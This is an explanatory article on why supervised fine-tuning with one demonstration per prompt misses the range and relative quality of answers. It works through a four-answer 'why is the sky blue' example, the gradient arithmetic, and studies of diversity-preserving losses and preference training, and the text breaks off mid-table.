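# Why fine-tuning on one human answer per prompt misses the diversity and relative quality of human preferences

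## Demonstrations, comparisons and what each is meant to teach

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training chatbots and other language models. Developers take a model that has already trained on a vast amount of text, collect prompts with a good answer to each, and adjust the model until it is more likely to produce those answers. Each prompt usually comes with only one answer, which is limited evidence of what people want, because a prompt can have many good answers, bad answers differ in how bad they are, and people disagree about which is which. Many developers therefore follow SFT with preference training, which uses records of people's choices between two answers.

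### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, teaches the model only to assign a probability to every token that could come next in a given text. To generate an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt may well produce different answers.

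The same numbers give the probability of a whole answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the training that comes after pretraining, write it as a product. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer y:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π stands for the model, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when training raises the probability of one answer, it must lower the total probability of the others.

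A high probability means that the text is likely to follow the prompt, but such text may be useless as an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on preference training, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A model that has only been pretrained might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The model has learned the answer, Paris, but more questions are a likelier continuation.

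### What an SFT record contains

An SFT record consists of a prompt and one answer, called the demonstration, which the model should learn to reproduce. At each token position, the model receives the prompt plus the demonstration so far, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the demonstration's next token more probable. The algorithm tries to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstration.

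Only the answer counts towards the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, describes an SFT collection of about 9 million samples and 44.5 billion tokens. Masking the user messages, system instructions and tool outputs left 27 billion tokens for the model to imitate.

The phrase "human answer" needs a caveat, because people no longer write most demonstrations. OpenAI's influential 2022 model, InstructGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples that came mainly from people. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have since largely replaced human ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation and drew all their data from 17 public datasets, several of which contain model-written answers. The source of the answers affects whose habits the model picks up, but each record is still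 a prompt and an answer to copy, so an argument about that format applies to both human and model-written demonstrations.

The practice of using one answer per prompt also has exceptions. In *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe repeating some mathematics and programming prompts with different answers. For one set of Python problems, they had a model write up to 16 solutions per prompt, then used test cases to filter out the incorrect ones. The model being fine-tuned was therefore trained on several ways of solving the same problem, but not on the failed attempts.

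### What a comparison record contains

A comparison record has a prompt, two answers and a choice between them. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, illustrates the difference with two correct explanations of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. The prompt asks for two sentences, but only one explanation keeps to that limit, and the other runs to a page. An SFT record could contain the short explanation, while a comparison record contains both and marks the short one as preferred.

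Raschka points out that the preferred answer in a comparison need not be the only valid one, and the rejected answer need not be entirely wrong. Lambert adds that both answers may be correct, or both incorrect, and the label means only that one was better than the other. The label also omits the reason for the choice, so if the preferred answer is shorter, friendlier and more accurate, nobody can tell from the label which of those differences decided it. Pairs that differ in one respect are more informative. So are pairs in which the rejected answer is plausible, because a model that already writes decent explanations learns little from seeing one preferred to gibberish.

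In the classic set-up, the model produces both answers after SFT, and a person picks one. On a mathematics problem, a program can instead mark the correct solution as preferred. Ettinger and colleagues built many of their pairs without a judge. They took the preferred answer from a large model and the other from a much smaller one in the same family, assuming that the larger model reasons better.

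Apart from what they teach, comparisons have a practical advantage, which is that judging is easier than writing. A rater who could not write a good explanation of gradient descent may still see which of two explanations is clearer. Lambert counts this among the main reasons comparison data work so well.

### The usual order of training

SFT usually comes before preference training. Lambert describes three stages in InstructGPT. SFT came first, and comparisons on about 33,000 prompts then trained a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, in which the language model generated its own answers and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains on the comparisons without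 a separate reward model. Raschka gives practical reasons for starting with SFT. It teaches the model to answer questions in the right format, so preference training doesn't have to, and it yields candidate answers good enough to be worth comparing. It also supplies a reference model, a fixed copy that keeps the model from drifting too far during preference training. He adds that not every preference method mathematically requires this order.

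Recent recipes have more stages, and some leave comparisons out. Ettinger and colleagues used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that came largely from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Chang and colleagues put six stages of reinforcement learning between SFT and RLHF, leaving RLHF until last because judgements of open-ended quality are the easiest kind of reward for a model to exploit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes no RLHF, and every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, finds that developers often skip the preference stage for such tasks. Comparisons therefore matter most for tasks that no program can check, such as explanations, advice and most conversation.

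### The argument against demonstrations alone

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, a July 2023 survey, Wang, Zhong and colleagues at Huawei consider the main limitation of SFT to be that it teaches a model only about the best answers and "cannot provide fine-grained comparisons to suboptimal ones". Suboptimal answers can be anything from a little long-winded to dangerous. On this view, a model can finish SFT with plenty of examples of what to write but no information about which departures from them would be harmless.

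Wang and colleagues make this point in one sentence and offer no experiment for it there. It hardly needs one, because it concerns only what the records contain. An SFT record doesn't include a worse answer to the prompt, so it provides no basis for ranking answers. Lambert describes the same gap in terms of the training method. SFT moves the model towards a particular text one token at a time, while preference training works on whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid.

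An SFT record contains the answer that one writer or model produced when asked for a good one. The record has no field showing whether that answer is better than all others, so calling it the best is an assumption by whoever assembled the data, and probably a false one for a fair number of prompts.

A more serious objection is that models generalise. They train on thousands or millions of records and may learn patterns that no single record could establish. Raschka notes that a model can learn concision from consistently concise demonstrations, without comparisons. Pretraining data also includes a great deal of text in which people correct errors and complain about bad explanations, so a model may already be fairly good at recognising poor answers after SFT. Demonstrations still do not *specify* a ranking, but whether a model learns a tolerable one anyway is a question for experiments.

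In their survey, Wang and colleagues criticise the use of demonstrations alone, but they do not recommend dropping SFT. They observe in the same passage that many preference methods keep the SFT loss, or the model that SFT produced, as a stabiliser.

### Three things one answer might be asked to convey

People who say that a single demonstration "misses human preferences" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

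Diversity may mean the range of good answers to a prompt. A child's question about the weather might have dozens of good replies, but the dataset contains only one. More demonstrations can help with this shortage of samples. The Python problems in Olmo 3, for example, have up to 16 solutions each. Collecting more demonstrations costs more, but the kind of data stays the same.

They may instead mean the ranking of worse answers, which more demonstrations alone do not supply. Somebody could collect a thousand excellent replies to the child's question and still have no record of whether a dull but accurate reply is better or worse than a charming falsehood. To learn that from the data, a model needs records that include the inferior answers and indicate their relative quality, for example through comparisons. Wang and colleagues were concerned with this missing ranking, which is easy to confuse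 with a lack of variety because both lead to the complaint that one answer isn't enough.

Diversity may also mean the differences between people. In their broad survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) stress that preferences vary so much between individuals and cultures that a single target for everyone becomes an ill-posed goal. A demonstration reflects the taste of the person who wrote it, just as a comparison reflects the taste of the rater who made the choice. Once developers pool many raters' choices without recording who chose what, these differences are as hard to recover from comparisons as from demonstrations. Lambert lists it as an open question whether disagreement between raters should count as noise or as a signal. Comparisons therefore have a clear advantage over demonstrations for ranking answers, but not automatically for capturing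 differences between people.

### An example with four answers

An invented example helps to distinguish these. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Suppose the model can give only four answers and, before fine-tuning, assigns them the probabilities in the last column.

| Answer | Character | Roughly how it goes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The demonstration: correct and clear | Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air bounces the blue part around much more than the red, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky. | 0.10 |
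| B | Equally good, by another approach | Stir a few drops of milk into a glass of water and shine a torch through it. From the side it looks bluish. The air does something similar to sunlight. | 0.30 |
| C | Correct but too technical | Molecules scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength, so short wavelengths dominate diffuse skylight. | 0.20 |
| D | Fluent and false | The sky is blue because it reflects the sea. | 0.40 |

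The restriction to four answers is artificial, since a real model spreads its probability over a vast number of texts, including many small variations on each of these. The ordering of the probabilities is more realistic, because pretraining favours text that people are likely to write, whether or not it is true, and the story about the sea is short, familiar and easy to tell.

The SFT record for this prompt contains only the question and answer A. Leaving out B narrows the range of good answers, since B would serve a ten-year-old just as well, but a second demonstration could add it. The record also doesn't show how C and D rank against each other. C would lose most children almost immediately, though a patient adult could explain it to them. D would satisfy the child completely but leave them with a false belief. Most teachers would readily choose C over D, but adding more answers as good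 as A and B would not record that preference, however many were added.

People differ even in which of the good answers they prefer. One child will want to fetch the milk and the torch, while another will want a two-sentence reply so she can get back to what she was doing. A ten-year-old who has just learned about wavelengths might be thrilled with C.

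## How training on one answer lowers the probability of other good answers

In the blue sky example, the SFT record contains only answer A, so any probability that A gains in training must come from B, C and D. Some of it comes from B, the equally good answer with the milk and the torch.

### The loss and its gradient

For this record, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log π(A | x)

If the model gives A a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30, using natural logarithms. The loss would reach zero only if that probability were one.

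A neural network doesn't produce probabilities directly. It computes a number for each option, the logit, which can be positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Writing s(y) for the logit of answer y:

π(y | x) = exp(s(y)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C)) + exp(s(D))]

Putting this into the loss gives −s(A) plus the logarithm of the sum in the square brackets. The gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to each logit, and training reduces the loss by moving every logit against that slope. The changes are proportional to

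1 − π(A | x) for answer A, and −π(y | x) for every other answer y.

A starts at a probability of 0.10, so the four logits change in the proportions +0.90, −0.30, −0.20 and −0.40. The last column below shows the probabilities after one step. The step size is one, far larger than in a real training run, to make the effect visible.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
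|---|---|---|---|
| A (the demonstration) | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.27 |
| B (equally good) | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| C (too technical) | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| D (false) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

B's logit falls further than C's, even though B is the better answer, only because the model gave B a higher probability to begin with. The formula has no term for the quality of an answer.

A real model applies this formula at every token position, over its whole vocabulary instead of four answers. The example is exact only for a model that could adjust each answer separately. A real model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so an update towards A can also make similar texts more likely, including bad ones.

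Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the same gradient for single tokens and raise two objections to it. First, it pushes down every token except the target, however sensible the alternatives are. If the training text reads "I like coffee", the update makes "tea" less likely after "I like", although plenty of people like tea. Second, the process has no natural end. As long as any alternative keeps some probability, the gradient is not zero, and another pass over the same record moves more probability to the target. In the example with A and B, two further steps raise A to 0.66 and lower B to 0.12. A hundred more would leave B with almost no probability.

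Cross-entropy had earlier worked well for classifying images. Lowering the probability of other answers does little harm there, because a photograph of a cat has only one correct label.

### What unlimited demonstrations would do

Both objections are strongest when training repeats the same answer. Suppose instead that the demonstrations come from many people, and 45% of them would answer the question about the sky with something like A, 35% with B, 15% with C and 5% with D. These percentages, like the rest of the example, are invented. A record containing B raises B's logit by 0.70, and a record containing any other answer lowers it by 0.30. The average change is 0.35 × 0.70 − 0.65 × 0.30 = +0.05, so B now becomes more probable.

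In general, the average change in an answer's logit is its share among the writers minus its probability under the model. These changes cancel out when the model gives each answer as often as people do, so training on such data has a stopping point. Li and colleagues accept that, with enough data, minimizing cross-entropy amounts to matching the distribution that the data came from.

A model can learn how often people give different kinds of answers even when it sees only one answer per prompt. Its training data might contain thousands of children's questions, each with a single answer, such as a plain explanation of why the sky is blue or a kitchen experiment showing why ice floats. If about a third of the answers involve an experiment, the model can learn to suggest one about a third of the time, including for questions it has never seen.

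Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, state the conditions for this precisely. Suppose that the writers' habits, meaning the probability of each answer to each prompt, match one of N candidate descriptions known in advance. Training selects the candidate that makes the m observed answers most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the selected candidate and the truth is then no more than

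6 log(2N/δ) / m

This distance measures how far apart two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 2. With a million candidates, 10,000 records of one answer each and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.01, so one answer per prompt is more than enough.

The guarantee depends on the list of candidates being limited. If the list has to include every possible mixture of correct answers to every prompt, it is infinite, and Joshi and colleagues prove that the same procedure can then fail however many records it gets. On a prompt in the training set, the procedure copies the observed frequencies, so if the prompt has a single record, that answer gets all the probability. On a new prompt, it may go badly wrong. For example, if the only possible answers are 0 and 1 and every demonstration gives 0, the data fit equally well whether only 0 is correct or both answers are, so the procedure can answer 1 to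 every new prompt.

A language model falls between these extremes. It doesn't choose from a short list, but it doesn't treat each prompt as unrelated to the rest either. How well it recovers the range of human answers therefore depends on the data, and pretraining comes much closer to the favourable case than SFT does. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), an early paper on training schedules, argues for using each text only once. A single pass over a large dataset is practically the same as drawing fresh text from the underlying source, whereas repeated passes supply the same samples again and again, which a source with endless variety would never do.

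### Why SFT datasets fall short of this

SFT datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers select their contents deliberately. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study from the company Baseten, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used four customer datasets in which a model had revised each draft until it passed an evaluation. They value these datasets because the target answers don't contradict each other. This suits a business that wants consistent output, but the proportions of different answers in such a dataset reflect the selection process, so a model can't learn from them how much people's own answers would have varied.

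Developers also make several passes, called epochs, over small datasets, so the model trains on the same answer to each prompt repeatedly. O'Neill and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples got worse after about two epochs. With further passes, judged quality did not improve and the models became worse at following general instructions. Tripling the number of distinct examples lowered the held-out loss in every experiment on three models of different sizes, but training for more than about two epochs still wasn't worthwhile.

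Repeating examples can improve results, however, when the training answers are long worked solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) held the number of training updates fixed and compared many passes over a few examples with one pass over many. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, Olmo3-7B trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat the same model trained once on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points. By the end of its 128 epochs, the model had memorised the training answers almost perfectly, and its held-out loss was still rising.

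The share of problems that the model solved in at least one of several attempts also rose, from 40% after one epoch to 74% after 32, with the same number of updates. Much of this gain probably comes from the model learning to finish its solutions within the length limit. It finished only 24% of them after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32, and an unfinished solution can't be correct. Too much repetition can lower the share of problems solved in at least one attempt. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, it peaked at about 51% after 16 epochs and fell to 38% by 128.

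A model's average success rate can also rise while it solves fewer problems given several attempts at each. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. With four attempts at each, its chance of solving any one of them at least once is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If training then makes it always give the same answer, correct for one problem and incorrect for the other, its average success rate is still 50%, but it solves only one of the two problems even with four attempts. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern on school mathematics problems. With longer SFT, success rates on individual problems moved towards 0% or 100%, and the share of problems solved in at least one of many attempts fell.

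### How much variety SFT removes in practice

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) report the broadest measurements in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions and machine-written answers. Three of the models had only been pretrained, which matters because later stages, including preference training, can also narrow a model's output.

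Each model answered 129 short prompts ten times, both before and after SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured the overlap of words and phrases between the ten answers with Self-BLEU, a metric from 0 to 100 on which higher scores mean more similar answers. Another language model rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 5.

| Model | Self-BLEU before SFT | Self-BLEU after SFT | Quality before | Quality after |
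|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 17.6 | 46.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Every model became more repetitive on these prompts and improved in quality. The results were similar on a second test, in which the models wrote endings for 100 short stories, except that Qwen-3-8B's overlap fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to the model's earlier training, because before SFT it kept reasoning step by step instead of continuing the story. When they repeated the experiment with another dataset, UltraFeedback, Qwen-3-8B's overlap on the stories rose slightly.

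The models saw the data only once, so variety can drop without repeated passes. It is harder to say how much of the drop comes from the loss function, because a language model wrote Alpaca's answers, and a model that reproduced their distribution perfectly might still sound more uniform than one trained on the whole web. Klypa and Cherednichenko propose that variety drops because the model neglects rarer patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets what it learned in pretraining. Changing the loss function does help, as described below, but that alone can't show how much of the original drop came from accurately imitating a uniform dataset.

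Some of the lost variety was also worthless. A pretrained model that goes off topic will produce ten very different answers, and the lower quality scores before SFT suggest that some of this happened. Li and colleagues' comparison reduces this problem because they put five worked examples in the prompt to show the pretrained model what an answer should look like. They sampled 32 answers to each of 100 questions. On their scale, which is 100 minus Self-BLEU, diversity fell only from 73.6 before SFT to 71.1 after it. They suspect that the examples had already restricted the pretrained model's output somewhat. The 2.5-point drop is much smaller than the 30-point rise in overlap, but the experiments also differ in data and sampling, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

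Whether a narrower model is worse depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues argue that most people who ask a question want one good answer and don't care whether the model could have given others. By that standard, a model that always gives A is no worse. Variety matters more to someone who asks for ten story ideas, or to a developer who wants to sample many solutions and keep the best. It also matters for preference training, because a rater's choice between two nearly identical answers provides little information.

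### Keeping more options within SFT

Li and colleagues start from a simple alternative to the usual update. Their rule takes probability only from the model's most likely option at each step, and it stops once the target is in the lead. In the four-answer example, with a step size of one and each transfer proportional to the leading option's probability, the rule takes probability from D, then B, then D again. It stops with A at 0.31, B at 0.24, and C and D at 0.22 each. B ends with twice the probability it had after three steps of ordinary training.

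Their practical method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), is a softer version. It replaces π(y | x) in the gradient with a sharpened distribution q, where q(y) is proportional to π(y | x) raised to the power 1/β, and β is between 0 and 1. Likely alternatives then account for more of the update and unlikely ones for less. If A has reached a probability of 0.70 and the other answers have 0.10 each, ordinary SFT still raises A's logit by 0.30 and lowers each of the others by 0.10. With β at 0.7, GEM raises A's logit by about 0.16 and lowers each of the others by about 0.05.

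Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with the logits divided by β, which makes GEM simple to implement. The equivalence also means there is no longer a stopping point, so if training keeps repeating the same answer, GEM's update reaches zero only when that answer has all the probability. GEM gets there more slowly than ordinary cross-entropy, and a short fine-tuning run ends long before that.

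Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback for three epochs, using either cross-entropy or GEM as the loss. GEM produced more varied answers, but the extra variety helped only when a separate step selected among the samples. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the share solved in at least one of 100 attempts was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM, while the success rates for single attempts were 32.7% and 32.6%. In chat, when a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GEM's answers beat GPT-4's in 50.4% of comparisons, against 47.3% for cross-entropy. When the answer was picked at random, the figures were 24.9% for GEM and 24.5% for cross-entropy.

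Klypa and Cherednichenko's own method, TOFU (tempered focal loss), adds a weight to GEM's gradient. The weight depends on p, the probability that the model already gives to the target token. With the setting they chose, it is

(1 − p)³ − 3p(1 − p)² log p

The weight is about 1.29 at p = 0.1 and about 0.004 at p = 0.9. The model therefore keeps learning unusual wording in the demonstrations but almost stops training on tokens it already predicts confidently.

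On the short prompts, Mistral-12B's overlap was 44.5 after ordinary SFT, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with TOFU. All six models gave more varied answers with TOFU than with GEM, but their quality scores with TOFU were 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than with ordinary SFT. A diversity score means little by itself. Another loss in the comparison, λ-PR, reduced Mistral's overlap to 2.9, far below the pretrained model's 12.7, but also reduced its quality to 2.0.

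In mathematics, too, TOFU widened the range of problems a model could solve but made it less reliable. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of GSM8K's school problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 81.7% after ordinary SFT. But its average attempt succeeded 46.8% of the time, down from 60.1%, so the ordinary model would be better for someone who wants a single answer. Klypa and Cherednichenko had also sampled the TOFU model at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, because its results varied too much at the usual temperature.

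A more obvious repair is to add a reward for entropy to the usual loss, but this has worked poorly in SFT. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model trained this way inserts fragments of code and foreign words into a paragraph about Atlantis. They attribute this to the entropy term, which they say raises the probability of tokens nobody would use along with that of plausible alternatives. Klypa and Cherednichenko dispute part of the mathematics, because they calculate that the gradient for very unlikely tokens vanishes instead of exploding. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a plain entropy term made models less certain of the next token but did not help them solve more problems within 32 attempts. The paper's alternative raises entropy only where the model is already uncertain.

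*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. The next token after "5 × 3 =" should be 15, but the opening words of a solution can vary freely. The method adds a term, (p − ½)², to the usual loss only at positions where the combined probability of the two most likely tokens is below a threshold. This term pulls p, the probability of the target token, towards one half.

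With Llama-3.2-3B, Self-BLEU on competition problems fell from 43.1 to 35.6. Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was slightly lower after SFT, at 22.0% against 22.3%, but after a round of reinforcement learning the more varied model reached 37.7% and the ordinary one 35.7%. A second model gained 1.2 points in the same way. GEM, which doesn't distinguish between positions this way, did worse than cross-entropy both before and after reinforcement learning. The result is sensitive to the threshold, though. Llama's two-point advantage almost disappeared at two other settings and became a loss at a third.

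### Adding more answers to the data

All of these methods try to protect answers that the data leave out. A developer can instead put them in, as the Olmo 3 team did for its Python problems. The usual objective then averages over the answers in the set Y for each prompt:

maximize (1/|Y|) × the sum of log π(y | x) over every y in Y

If Y contains A and B, each gets a target share of one half. The first step raises A's logit by 0.40 and B's by 0.20, and lowers C's by 0.20 and D's by 0.40. Even with endless repetition, the model settles at a probability of one half each for A and B. Adding B as a second demonstration therefore completely removes the loss in B's probability that training on A alone causes.

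Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, used this objective to try to make a model's false answers easier to detect. One way to detect them is to ask the same question several times and check whether the meaning of the answer changes. This method fails when the model repeats the same mistake. In a test with Llama-3-8B, about 12% of the wrong answers were identical in all ten samples. Li, Dai and Li hoped that a model trained on several answers per question would vary more when it was wrong.

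They tested three models on three sets of questions and measured AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In seven of the nine cases, models trained on several answers detected wrong answers better than models trained with ordinary SFT. For Llama on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.807. But for Mistral on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it fell from 0.749 to 0.710, and Llama also did worse on one of the sets.

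A language model wrote the additional answers in this experiment by paraphrasing the original, and a check removed any that differed from it in meaning. For the question about the sky, this would produce many ways of saying that air scatters blue light more than red, but never the answer about the glass of milk. More answers per prompt add only as much variety as their source provides, which is very little when one model rewords one answer.

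### How common an answer is and how good it is

If a developer solved all these problems by collecting answers from thousands of people and using a loss that reproduced their distribution exactly, the model would learn how often people write each answer. The developer could sometimes infer from these frequencies which answer is better, if good answers are more common than bad ones, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

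In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) consider the simplest case, in which a prompt has two possible answers, only one of them right, and the demonstrator gives the right one with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner that may return only one answer needs on the order of 1/ε² records to find out which answer is more common when the difference is small. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, ε is 0.01, and the learner needs on the order of 10,000 records for this one prompt. A learner that may return two answers, and gets credit for the better one, can return both without estimating the difference. This is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. In the experiments with GEM, test programs and a reward model were used to select the answer.

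The example also makes the favourable assumption that the right answer is the more common one. People may write an answer often because it is short or because they heard it at school, and B may be rare because few people would think of the milk. A curator can add a judgement of quality to the dataset by deleting false answers such as D before training. But the remaining records don't show that judgement, because D is now missing just like every good answer that nobody happened to write. A loss that preserves the probability of missing answers therefore preserves D's too. With the stopping rule that led to GEM, D still had a probability of 0.22 at the end. If the curator leaves the answers as they are, and more people repeat the story about the sea than think of the milk, a model that matches them perfectly will also produce the story about the sea more often.

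## Why the training loss cannot tell a small fault from a serious one

Suppose two models each give answer A, the demonstration, with probability 0.40. They differ only in how they distribute the remaining 0.60 among other answers.

| Model | A (demonstration) | B (equally good) | C (too technical) | D (false) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.916 |

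Both models have a loss of −log 0.40, or about 0.92, because the loss depends only on the demonstration's probability. But the first model gives a good answer nine times in ten and never a false one, while the second usually gives the false answer that the sky reflects the sea. A worse model can even have a lower loss. If the second model gave A a probability of 0.45 and D 0.55, its loss would be 0.80, and a developer comparing the two by loss alone would pick it.

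Further training on A lowers the probability of D in the second model, but only because D is likely in that model. One more step of the same size as before raises the probability of A to 0.65 in the first model and 0.69 in the second. The second model now has the lower loss, although it still gives the false answer 31% of the time.

A second demonstration, B, would sharply raise the second model's loss, because that model almost never gives B. But it wouldn't help anyone choose between C and D. Suppose two new models assign probability 0.45 to each of A and B, and one assigns the remaining 0.10 to C while the other assigns it to D. Both have an average loss of 0.80 over the two demonstrations, and their losses stay equal however many people write answers like A and B. The losses would differ only if some people wrote C or D, and the difference would depend only on how often they wrote each.

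### Three causes of the mismatch

A team at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), gives three reasons why a model can fit such demonstrations well and still write poor summaries.

The loss treats important errors, such as inventing a fact, the same as unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. Both kinds can occur in a single sentence of answer A, "Air bounces the blue part around much more than the red". If the model splits its probability evenly between "bounces" and "scatters", that position adds 0.69 to the loss. An even split between "blue" and "red" two words later also adds 0.69, though "red" would reverse the explanation.

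One remedy is to give some tokens more weight than others, but this requires a source for the weights. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) derived them from corrections. ChatGPT revised a model's poor answers as lightly as possible, using a better answer as a guide. A program then compared the two versions, and training raised the probability of tokens the revision had added and lowered that of tokens it had removed. The resulting model beat the fine-tuned model it started from by 3.2 points. That improvement depended on more than demonstrations, because each record paired a bad answer with a better one and a reward model had selected the prompts worth correcting.

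The second cause is that SFT raises the probability of every demonstration, including the poor ones, which can be common. On a standard collection of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. Selecting demonstrations carefully can largely fix this problem without changing the kind of data.

The third problem arises when the model generates text. In training, it predicts each token from a demonstration's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it begins "The sky is blue because it reflects", it has written something that doesn't appear in answer A, and training on A has done little to prepare it for what comes next. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, cite older theory on imitation, in which the harm from such errors can grow with the square of the answer's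 length. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, and everything after the first mistake is bad. A 100-token answer will then have about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 200-token answer will have about 19.

In robotics, the usual fix is to let the learner make mistakes and practise recovering from them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this reasoning carries over directly to language models, which cannot take back tokens they have written. A model can write a correction after a mistake, but only if it has learned to.

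Only the first of these causes concerns the relative quality of answers. A perfectly curated dataset would remove the second, and the third would shrink as the model matched the demonstrations more closely.

### How training on good answers can raise bad ones

A small experiment suggests that fine-tuning only on good answers can make bad ones more likely too. In *ORPO*, a paper that proposes a new preference method, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They trained only on the preferred, or chosen, replies and tracked the log probability of the rejected ones, which rose along with that of the chosen replies. Some rejected replies ended up more probable than their chosen counterparts.

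Hong and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss for having no penalty on rejected answers. The formula does lack one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient still lowers the probability of every alternative when training can adjust each answer separately. In a real model, similar texts share parameters, so their probabilities can rise together.

In the blue sky example, A and D are both short, plain and suited to a child, so suppose that half of any push on A's logit also reaches D's, and vice versa. In the first step, A's own push is +0.90 and D's is −0.40, so D's logit changes by −0.40 + 0.45 = +0.05. Although A is the only training answer, D's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42, whereas with separate logits it fell to 0.30. Over the next two steps, D's probability falls to 0.38 and then 0.31, because A is now more probable, so the push on A's logit is weaker and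 adds less to D's.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found the same rise and fall in real models. They start from a general formula for how one small training step on one text changes the log probabilities for another:

change ≈ −(step size) × (normalisation) × (similarity) × (prediction gap)

The prediction gap is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the training target, and it drives the update. Similarity measures how much a parameter change that affects one text also affects another. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with handwritten digits. Training a network on a picture of a 4 makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, but has little effect on how it classifies digits that look different. Normalisation keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

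For the language models, they took 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's, and fine-tuned on the chosen answers for several epochs. The models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. After every 100 examples, Ren and Sutherland measured the probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts:

| Answer to the prompt | What happened to its log probability |
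|---|---|
| The chosen answer, used in training | Rose throughout |
| The rejected answer | Rose slightly, then fell |
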